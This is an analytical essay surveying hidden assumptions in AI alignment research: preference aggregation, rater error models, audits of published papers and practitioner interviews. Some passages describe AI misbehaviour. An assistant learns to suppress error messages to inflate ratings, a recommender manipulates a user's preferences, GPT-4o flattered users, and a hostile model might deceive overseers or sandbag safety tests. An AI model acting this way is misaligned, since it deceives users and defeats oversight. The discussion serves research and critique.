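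*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues for aligning AI with openly stated axioms rather than with observed behaviour, because people can define rational axioms reasonably well but are rather bad at acting on them. The paper points out that learning from observed preferences requires a well-defined population, a representative sample and no hidden factor that distorts the results. When these conditions fail, more data will not remove most of the resulting errors. But stated axioms can hide assumptions too, as the long dispute over completeness shows.

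There are also good arguments for modelling users by their preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report many of them themselves. Economists have had great success in modelling people as preference maximisers. A reward function is compact and gives guidance in cases that nobody has rated. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people willingly trade one value against another, so combining their values into a single score does little harm.

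The main theoretical argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI system's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

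U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The requirement of unanimity is hard to reject, so a critic has to attack the other premises, such as the assumption that everyone has complete preferences. Someone with incomplete preferences has no single utility function to include in the sum.

A defender of the preference model can also ask who decides what a good assistant does. Users' preferences are a check on the developer, and that check weakens if the developer can overrule them by appealing to the assistant's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the standards should come from fair negotiation or, where people have not negotiated, from what they would agree to if they did. Relying on hypothetical agreement leaves a good deal of power with whoever judges what people would agree to.

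This dispute is partly about ethics, and no theorem will settle it. But the formal model of the user also contains narrower assumptions whose consequences a critic can calculate.

### Raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) drops the assumption that all raters share one reward. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It then examines what the standard fitting procedure produces when raters disagree.

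Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula rank the options by their Borda count. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The result holds for unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. The best-fitting rewards predict as many wins for each option as it had in the record. An option with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the options with the most wins get the highest rewards.

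Suppose that 55 per cent of raters rank x over y over z, and 45 per cent rank y over z over x. If the developer shows all pairs equally often, the options win these shares of their comparisons:

| Option | Against x | Against y | Against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| y | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| z | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The fitted reward ranks y first, although a majority of raters prefers x to each of its rivals. It scores y about 0.53 higher than x, which implies that raters choose x over y only 37 per cent of the time, when they actually do so 55 per cent of the time. A developer who showed the same pair to many raters would notice the discrepancy, but one who sent most pairs to a single rater, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would not.

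If the developer removes z, which nobody ranks first, only the comparison between x and y is left, and x wins it with 55 per cent. This puts x first, although nobody has changed their mind about x or y. The developer could also put x first by keeping z and showing x against y more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. The choice of which pairs to show decides the result here, even though it looks like a matter of collecting data efficiently.

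The computer correctly finds the rewards that best fit the record, but pooling the raters' comparisons amounts to an unstated voting rule. The rule may be a good one here, since everybody ranks y first or second while 45 per cent of raters put x last. But an election decided by head-to-head majorities would choose x. People who design elections argue openly about such differences, whereas a developer who pools comparisons adopts one of the rules without discussing it.

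Borda elections also reward dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, the raters who favour x could pretend to rank z above y. The average for y would then fall to 45 per cent and the average for z would rise to 50, while x would stay at 55 and win. Paid contractors may not care enough to do this, but an organised group of users might.

In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts the few who need the money. The comparisons it learns from record which answer each student preferred but not how much the difference mattered to them.

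This also affects the defence of preferences, because Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, whereas a Borda count uses only each person's ranking of the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove, in favour of current practice, that the fitted reward does rank options by average utility if hidden context only adds noise to each option's utility and the noise has the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Someone who wants to justify pooled comparisons by Harsanyi's argument should therefore show that disagreement among raters looks like this kind of noise. It does not in the Pell Grant case, where disagreement is concentrated on one subject.

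As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested the idea on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined, a drop which revealed that the model was missing information.

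They also tested the reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. A model that gave each answer a range of scores, and judged it by the bottom of that range, did so in 13 per cent of cases. It was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This is good evidence that dropping the premise can improve a system, although the experiment did not test how a finished chatbot behaves.

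Developers could also collect different data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that current methods still often assume uniform annotators and rely on comparisons between two options. In their subtitle, they argue for "the necessity of ternary preferences". In the example above, a rater who ranked all three options would reveal which group she belonged to, but she would not if she compared only y with z. Splitting such rankings into separate pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, loses the link between the pairs.

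### Errors with a direction

The usual model of human error in this field is Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person makes choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect choice. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

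Some mistakes about β are harmless. If its true value is 2 and the researcher assumes 1, the fitted utilities will be twice as large as they should be, but a machine that maximises them will behave as it would with the right ones. But suppose that raters are careful about mathematics, with β = 2, and careless about prose, with β = 0.5. A researcher who assumes 1 for both will overstate utility differences in mathematics by a factor of two and understate those in prose by the same factor. A system that has to trade one against the other will then give mathematics four times the weight it should have relative to prose. Skalse and Abate prove general theorems about which errors are tolerable.

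Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that researchers cannot avoid this problem by learning people's biases from the same data as their preferences, unless they make further assumptions. In the formula, only the product of β and U affects the probabilities, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same. A shopper who buys apples and leaves oranges may like apples and choose well, or may like oranges and reliably choose what she likes least. Researchers cannot tell which is true from any record of her shopping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that preferring the simpler explanation cannot rule out the second explanation either.

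The theorem matters even though nobody believes the perverse account. Researchers reject that account using a judgment about people that the data did not supply, and they need the same kind of judgment in less absurd cases, such as that of the labeller who favours confident answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit the possible explanations by assuming that people make rational use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. This is an assumption too, but experiments can test its consequences. If haste causes an error, raters given more time should make it less often.

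### Users who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Boltzmann formula and a single rater with a fixed reward, but drops the assumption that the rater sees everything the system does. The rater sees only part of it, such as a log of commands, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the expected value under that belief. Training on these judgments produces a system that maximises how good its work looks to the rater.

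For any piece of work,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where at most one of the two errors is above zero. Suppose that training produces a system whose work looks better on average than the best system's but is really worse. Then either the rater's average overestimate must have grown or the average underestimate must have shrunk. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training goes wrong in this way, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

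In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant must install two programs and can add a command that discards error messages. If the second installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the user sees a log that does not mention the second program. The user cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. Unless the user is suspicious enough, they rate this log higher than one that shows the error, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

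Suspicion also has a drawback. In the example of overjustification, a successful installation prints no message by default. A user who takes silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the job will teach it to print long logs, which the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The extra information is a fault because the user gives up something more valuable to get it.

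A researcher who knows that the rater has a limited view can make the obvious fix and include the rater's beliefs in the model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four settings. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback in that setting does not determine the right answer.

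This uncertainty remains because some outcomes look the same to the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that gives enormous value to success with error hiding on, and correspondingly less to success with it off, fits the feedback perfectly, and more data of the same kind cannot rule it out.

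When the feedback is enough to determine the rater's values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the developer still has to find out what those beliefs are, and raters do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about a few features that matter to them. A developer could also pay for some full inspections, or find ways for raters to question the system about what it did.

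### Users who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same. It adds a variable θ to the standard model to represent the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

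In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure +100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it should start showing him conspiracy theories whenever it has at least three steps to plan for. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who never wants to see this material, and the converted Bob, who always does.

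The usual formalism has no place for this conflict, so its users resolve it without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks use the person's preferences at each moment. Standard training from human feedback is closer to using the final ones, because raters judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. The researchers then compared eight explicit ways of choosing whose judgment counts:

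| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
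| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present step only | Can still favour influence, and limits the system's ability |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

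A system that serves a person's initial preferences has no incentive to make that person easier to please, but it can hold them to a choice that makes them unhappy. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

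Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Shortening the system's planning horizon does not reliably help either. It can remove the incentive for slow manipulation, but it also leaves delayed harms out of the system's planning, such as users losing trust in a website that serves clickbait.

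The paper's most important observation is that the mathematics may not determine whether influencing a user's preferences is acceptable. If the numbers in Bob's example stayed the same, but the system introduced him to demanding music that he disliked at first and later loved instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve of the influence. Both stories have the same states, actions and rewards, so no rule based only on these can allow the music and prohibit the conspiracy theories.

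In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence people and try to say which influence is acceptable. They start from three axioms: preferences have layers, from passing wants to lasting values; preferences change over time; and people construct them partly through interaction, including by answering questions about them. As evidence for the third axiom, they cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the odds were the same.

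Their system still tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, but within limits. It must not set a person's layers of preference against one another beyond some tolerance, and the person must not end up rejecting how events unfolded. It must not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline, or increase the factual errors on which those preferences depend. When its estimate of what someone wants is uncertain, it should keep that person's options open.

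The limit on factual error separates Bob's two stories, because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs and music does not. Carroll and colleagues put beliefs and preferences into a single variable, θ. Kanwal and Tran's clearest improvement is to give beliefs a separate variable, which lets their model express a difference that the earlier one concealed. But their requirement that the person endorse the outcome at the end has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a system could meet it by changing what the person endorses. The limits on influence and error are supposed to prevent this.

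It is hard to say whether they would, because Kanwal and Tran don't specify the tolerances, the baseline or the measures of distance. They present the paper as a sketch and say that each of these choices involves empirical assumptions and moral commitments. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence. An engineer could not build their system yet, but could use the list of choices to see which ones are built into a simpler model by default.

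### The GPT-4o update as an impasse

All these results concern models, but Agre's test requires the predicted trouble to appear in working technology. Sycophancy, or telling people what pleases them, is a plausible case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

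The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its "primary reward signal", and Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the reward signals had previously kept sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by DeepLearning.AI, says that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. But users who tried it in a live comparison with the old version rated it well, and OpenAI released it.

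A year earlier, Carroll and colleagues had written that training on human feedback may lead a language model to win approval by any available means, including flattery. They were offering an explanation for sycophancy that researchers had already documented in language models, so this was not a bold prediction.

The case counts most clearly against the premise that people err at random. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Random errors in so many people's ratings would largely cancel out, but a shared weakness for praise would not. Users' limited view probably contributed too, since someone who has just read praise for a bad business plan usually can't see what is wrong with the plan. The case has less to do with disagreement among raters, because flattering everybody doesn't come from confusing one group's tastes with another's.

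The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is also weak evidence about changing preferences, because a few days are too short to show that the model had changed what people wanted. OpenAI did say, in a statement reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This resembles the criticism of treating users' preferences as fixed, but it would also fit an ordinary mistake about which data to collect.

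A preferentist can reasonably reply that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a poor measure of what users wanted, and that users' complaints, which also expressed preferences, corrected the error. The earlier version of the model had also learned from rewards, and it behaved better. On this view, OpenAI combined its rewards badly, and researchers don't need to give up any part of the formalism.

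But the ratings conflicted with the complaints, and the company needed a reason to act on the complaints. It described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and promised more guardrails for honesty, a principle in its published rules for model behaviour. This judgment concerns how an assistant ought to act, much as in the role-based account. A preferentist could reach the same judgment by arguing that users who understood what was happening would not want insincere praise. The incident is therefore a strong reason not to train on clicks alone, but it is consistent with both the role-based account and an appeal to better-informed preferences.

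An experiment could give more evidence about which premise failed. A developer could ask one group of users to rate a flattering answer immediately, and a second group to rate it after reading an expert's list of its faults. A third group could rate it a week later, after acting on the advice. If the list alone turned people against the answer, the problem would mainly be that users could not see its faults on their own. If they still preferred the flattering answer after reading the list, the developer would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and would have to decide on other grounds whether to call their choice a weakness or a preference.

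## Auditing published alignment research for unstated assumptions

A theorem can show how a premise affects a model of users, but not how many researchers rely on that premise. To find out, a critic can conduct an audit, which means reading a large set of published papers and recording, in the same way for each, what the authors state and what they leave out. Some of the broadest claims about hidden assumptions in alignment research now rest on audits, so the reliability of those claims depends on how well the auditors chose the papers and how much they agreed about what they read.

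### How an audit works

Social scientists call the method structured content analysis. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, describe the usual steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of documents.
2. They write a coding scheme, or rubric, which lists the questions to ask of each document and the permitted answers, with definitions and examples for borderline cases.
3. They train the readers, called coders, and revise the rubric if a trial run goes badly.
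4. Two or more coders independently answer the questions for at least some of the same documents, and the researchers calculate how often they agree.
5. The coders settle their disagreements by discussion or majority vote, and the researchers count the answers.

Geiger and colleagues applied these steps to papers in which researchers had trained programs to classify Twitter posts. They checked whether each paper reported who had labelled the training data and what instructions the labellers were given. For some questions, "no information" was among the most common answers.

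In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to find out what the field regards as good research. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what a field values. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights. Whenever a sentence praised a quality that was not on the list, they considered adding it. After they had annotated more than 3,500 sentences, their list had 59 values.

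Birhane and colleagues found the value of performance in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected their project to a societal need, and only one discussed possible harm. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues say that other researchers might have listed somewhat different values, and that they may have missed some themselves. They are more confident that the ethical values were missing because they had looked for those from the start. Audits are most useful for finding omissions like these, since readers without a list seldom notice them.

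Reading papers by hand is slow, so automating the labelling would help. Birhane and colleagues tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, but these missed new values and favoured the ones that are easy to spot. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) has a much broader scope, but it leaves introductions and full papers to future work. Abstracts show what authors want to advertise, so they are a poor source for the assumptions authors take for granted.

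### The audit of value alignment

Abeba Birhane also worked on *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the theory of human values that alignment research relies on. The team started from four "seed" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations: the 2017 backflip study by Christiano and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper, and two papers from Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds and sorted them by number of citations. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

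Five of the six authors coded the papers, with two coders for each. Their rubric had 13 questions, most with two possible answers plus "not applicable". The first draft of the rubric did not ask whether a paper defines values, because the auditors assumed that papers about value alignment would do so. They added the question after a first pass.

Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the papers they audited neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, as part of their method. In 91 per cent, the paper did not say which group of people the system should be aligned with. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory of value from economics, mostly without saying so. They also noticed an unexpected trend, which they call "alignment without humans",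 in which many papers used language models in place of human raters, often because people are slow and expensive. They added a question about this trend to the audit.

### Agreement between the coders

Smart and colleagues write that their coders agreed about 85 per cent of the time overall, but their table does not support this. Agreement on its 15 items ranges from 51 to 89 per cent and averages about 70, and only three items reach 85.

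Even the higher figures need care, because two coders who answered at random would sometimes agree. Suppose that each coder says "no definition" for 79 per cent of papers, without reading any of them. Both will say it for 0.79 × 0.79, or 62 per cent of papers, and both will say the opposite for 0.21 × 0.21, or 4 per cent. They will therefore agree on about 67 per cent of papers by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far coders do better than this:

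κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the question about definitions, the coders agreed 75 per cent of the time, when chance alone would produce about 67 per cent agreement. These figures give a kappa of about 0.25, close to the 0.22 that Smart and colleagues report.

Kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree. If nearly every paper gets the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower the score sharply. Birhane and colleagues report that their coders agreed 87 per cent of the time on which values a sentence expressed, but that kappa for the values in each paper was 0.45, which they call moderate. Because high chance agreement can lower kappa this much, Smart and colleagues also report an adjusted score that sets chance agreement at one half,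 regardless of how the coders tend to answer. The adjusted score for the question about definitions is higher, at 0.50.

But another audit, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), reached a higher ordinary kappa than any of the four main findings about alignment. It examined 284 papers that used people to evaluate computer-generated text. On its yes-or-no questions, the coders matched an agreed set of answers 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, though this test covered only five papers.

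| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa | Both coders said so, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 | 67% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in | 82% | 86% | 0.47 | 75% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 | 79% |
| Names no particular group | 91% | 80% | 0.30 | 81% |

The last column gives a rough lower limit for each finding, allowing for disagreement between the coders. If each share averages the two coders' answers, a paper on which they split adds half a paper to the total. Subtracting half the rate of disagreement gives the smallest share of papers for which both coders gave the same verdict. By this measure all four findings still describe a large majority of the sample, although a figure such as "79 per cent" is more exact than the coding allows. The last row is slightly inconsistent, because two coders who each found a named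 group in 9 per cent of papers could disagree about 18 per cent at most, but the table implies 20. Perhaps the team measured agreement before it discussed the hard cases, some of which it never resolved.

The paper on hidden context by Siththaranjan and colleagues is hard to classify. Smart and colleagues cite it among the 9 per cent of papers that base values on principles, because it draws on voting theory. But its method fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, so another coder could reasonably have put it with the 82 per cent.

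Several other findings are unreliable because the coders often disagreed. Smart and colleagues say that 53 per cent of the papers treat values as static, but the coders agreed on this only 51 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.13. They agreed 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper assumes one basic value or many, and 61 per cent on whether it locates values in individuals or in groups, where kappa was 0.03. Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to one, but the coding gives that argument little support. Using a method also does not commit a researcher to believing that its assumptions are true, since many people use a fixed reward function as an approximation.

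Smart and colleagues give inconsistent figures on human raters. They say that 29 of the 94 papers in their sample gave the number of raters, but that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

To their credit, Smart and colleagues published the table that makes these checks possible. Geiger and colleagues cite a finding that only one in nine qualitative papers in human-computer interaction reported any measure of agreement. Smart and colleagues also reply that they never claimed to offer an objective survey, and that kappa, a measure of agreement, treats coders as interchangeable, "which we are not". This is consistent with their complaint that developers ignore differences among raters. But their percentages pool the coders' answers much as a reward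 model pools raters' choices, so a reader who accepts the complaint should be equally wary of the percentages.

### The choice of papers

The audit's other problem is its sample, which better coding would not fix. All four seed papers are about learning from human feedback or preferences. Researchers who cite them are more likely than others to use the same techniques, and the auditors then found that most of the sample uses preferences and maximises a reward. Smart and colleagues partly concede this when they write that utility maximisation is an inherent part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it is "not surprising" that most of the papers adopt it. The 82 and 87 per cent figures therefore describe the literature that grew up around preference training and are poor estimates for alignment research as a whole.

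The sample does less to explain the other two findings, because a paper on preference training can still say what values are and whose they are. The auditors had also kept only papers in which values were a central concern, which makes the missing definitions more striking. Smart and colleagues say that they don't claim to have a complete sample, and that 94 papers is an acceptable number for close reading. That is fair, but close reading supports quotations and interpretations better than percentages for a field.

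*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers, drawn from the bibliographies of selected papers and from 734 results of a search for computer science papers up to November 2023 in Scopus, a database of published research. Most of the 172 took their ideas about values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed a fixed set of basic values shared across cultures, whereas a reader of the Smart audit would expect the theory to come from economics. The two reviews searched differently, and their samples overlap in subject but not much in method, since McKinlay and colleagues' search also brought in work on machine ethics, virtue ethics and norms.

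Both reviews found that researchers used terms loosely. McKinlay and colleagues observed that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for the target of alignment, and that definitions of value alignment were often shallow when authors gave them at all. Their review included only papers that attempted a definition, so it can't show how often authors gave none. Only one person coded the papers, so agreement between coders can't be calculated.

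Their way of reading did have one advantage. Because they let the categories emerge from the papers instead of writing questions in advance, they were able to notice an assumption that no rubric in these audits includes. Authors who explained why value alignment matters usually wrote as if the use of AI for important decisions were certain to happen, rather than something people might choose to avoid. A critic who began with a list of suspected assumptions would probably have missed this one, but measuring how common it is would now require adding it to a rubric.

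*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the reviews, covering 411 papers chosen from 34,213. It too reports that researchers use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably, and that many align AI with "general humans" without naming a group. The finding about vocabulary therefore appears in three reviews with different samples, and the finding about unnamed groups in two. This repetition supports both findings better than any single percentage does.

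Shen and colleagues are best known for a further claim, that researchers treat alignment as a static, one-way process in which AI adjusts to people. They propose a "bidirectional" view that also studies how people adjust to AI. The evidence for the claim is weaker than the size of the review suggests. Their introduction supports it by citing Wikipedia's article on AI alignment. Their coders agreed 78 per cent of the time on which parts of the bidirectional framework each paper addressed, a figure not corrected for chance. The reviewers had built that framework themselves, so a paper that doesn't discuss human adjustment may simply have been about something else. The idea did find an audience. According to *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), Hua Shen, who led the review, later started a workshop at one machine learning conference and a tutorial at another.

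### Three meanings of "alignment"

An auditor who counts papers about alignment assumes that they share a subject. Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński question this in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference. They asked what is supposed to be aligned with what in each use of the word, and they describe three answers, though they did not count papers.

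- Task reliability means that a system does what its users or developers want. The InstructGPT researchers used the word in this way when they wrote that untruthful or unhelpful models "are not aligned with their users".
- Social judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers intended can still fail this test if it makes people addicted or polarised.
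- Takeover avoidance means that a powerful future system does not pursue harmful aims of its own and escape human control. Researchers who worried about this were the first to use the phrase "AI alignment", around 2016.

Jha and colleagues argue that the aim of reducing harm to society competes with the aim of preventing an AI takeover. Their main example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. A researcher concerned with society will want to reduce it because it spreads misinformation. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable. If such a model had harmful aims, its better understanding of its own situation might help it deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on safety tests. Someone worried about a takeover may therefore oppose the improvement unless it comes with specific safeguards.

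Sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, raises a similar conflict. A developer can make a model less sycophantic by giving it better access to the facts and encouraging it to contradict users. According to Jha and colleagues, this could make the model more aware of its situation and would also give the developer more power to overrule what people believe.

The most plausible reply is that the three aims usually go together. Jha and colleagues say that Anca Dragan, one of the researchers who tested how well reward learning works when its model of people is wrong, hinted at this view in a public talk. They accept that some work serves several aims, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But they have not found a published argument that the aims are broadly compatible, and say anyone who believes this should supply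 one.

It is not clear why the burden should fall only on that side. Jha and colleagues show that a conflict is possible, but they do not measure one. Nearly any gain in competence could help a hostile system, so by the same reasoning a better spelling checker would count slightly against takeover avoidance. The size of the effect matters, and they leave for later research the question of how much methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming. They answer the demand for data by saying that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure anything. They cite a study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. Citation counts like these can show that there are two communities, but not whether their aims conflict.

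The distinction also affects how to read the audit by Smart and colleagues. They quote, for example, OpenAI researchers who were studying how weak supervisors might control stronger models: "We assume we do not need to solve hard philosophical questions of human values". In the full sentence, the researchers say they want a model that avoids "egregiously catastrophic outcomes". That goal may not require a definition of values, since almost everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe. The same omission would be much more serious in a paper whose goal was a chatbot suited to its users' values. An auditor could first sort the papers by Jha and colleagues' three meanings, then count missing definitions within each group.

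### From a count to a harm

The OpenAI researchers had also stated their assumption in the paper, so it was not hidden. The rubric includes a question about whether a paper defines values, but has no separate answer for authors who openly set that issue aside. Other authors may have thought about a question and never mentioned it. Geiger and colleagues point out that an auditor can see only the paper, not the study behind it. A team might have argued for weeks about who its raters should be, then cut that discussion to meet a page limit.

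Counting unstated assumptions also cannot show whether they did any damage. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied scientists in a laboratory. The scientists normally trusted their mass spectrometer without discussion, but when a result was drastically unexpected, they had to ask whether the machine or the theory was at fault. Geiger and colleagues accept taking tools for granted, because nobody can question everything at once. By the same reasoning, an assumption found in nine papers out of ten may be as harmless as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. A much more harmful assumption may appear in only one influential paper.

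A researcher could test a common assumption from the audit in an experiment. Smart and colleagues report that several papers in their sample trained or tested models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same data for their jailbreak test, in which the standard reward model preferred harmful answers more often than one that allowed for hidden context. A critic could therefore use this published test to look for the same fault in papers that rely on the dataset and treat its raters as a single person.

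## Writing assumptions down during a research project

An auditor who reads a finished paper can't recover the assumptions that its authors discussed and then cut. Researchers can record these assumptions as they work, and several procedures ask them to, from short forms to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. These records can only include assumptions that people notice early enough to write down, and they do little good unless somebody acts on them.

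### How practitioners handle assumptions

*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who worked on machine learning systems, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, chosen from 52 volunteers for their experience. The interviewers spent about an hour with each participant, asking how they defined, found and dealt with assumptions in their own work. Direct questions miss the assumptions that people hold unconsciously, so the interviewers also asked participants to analyse aloud extracts from the documentation of three language models (PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2).

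Mothilal and colleagues interpreted the answers using informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language. An argument has one or more premises and a target, which is the conclusion they support. An assumption is a premise that somebody adopts for a purpose. To keep a model simple, for instance, an engineer might assume that a column of data is unnecessary and drop it. The target of one argument can be a premise of the next, so assumptions can form chains.

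Many participants saw assumptions as separate from the technical work, either as axioms to build on or as limitations to mention at the end. One developer's most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", and the developer said there would be no work to do without it. Other participants tied assumptions to a particular part of the work, such as the quality of the data, which made the assumptions easier to examine but also easier to excuse. One scientist said the team had no time to check everything, so it assumed the data was correct.

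Almost all of them started projects with less information than they wanted and discovered their assumptions along the way, usually when a result surprised them. A technical lead described how the team would take some factors for granted, build a model, get results that looked too good, and only then ask whether the answers had leaked into the data. This is a sensible way to catch errors that make a model behave strangely, but a poor way to catch those that leave it looking normal. For example, a reward model that has learned raters' bias toward confident answers will predict their choices well, so its results will give nobody a reason to check for that bias.

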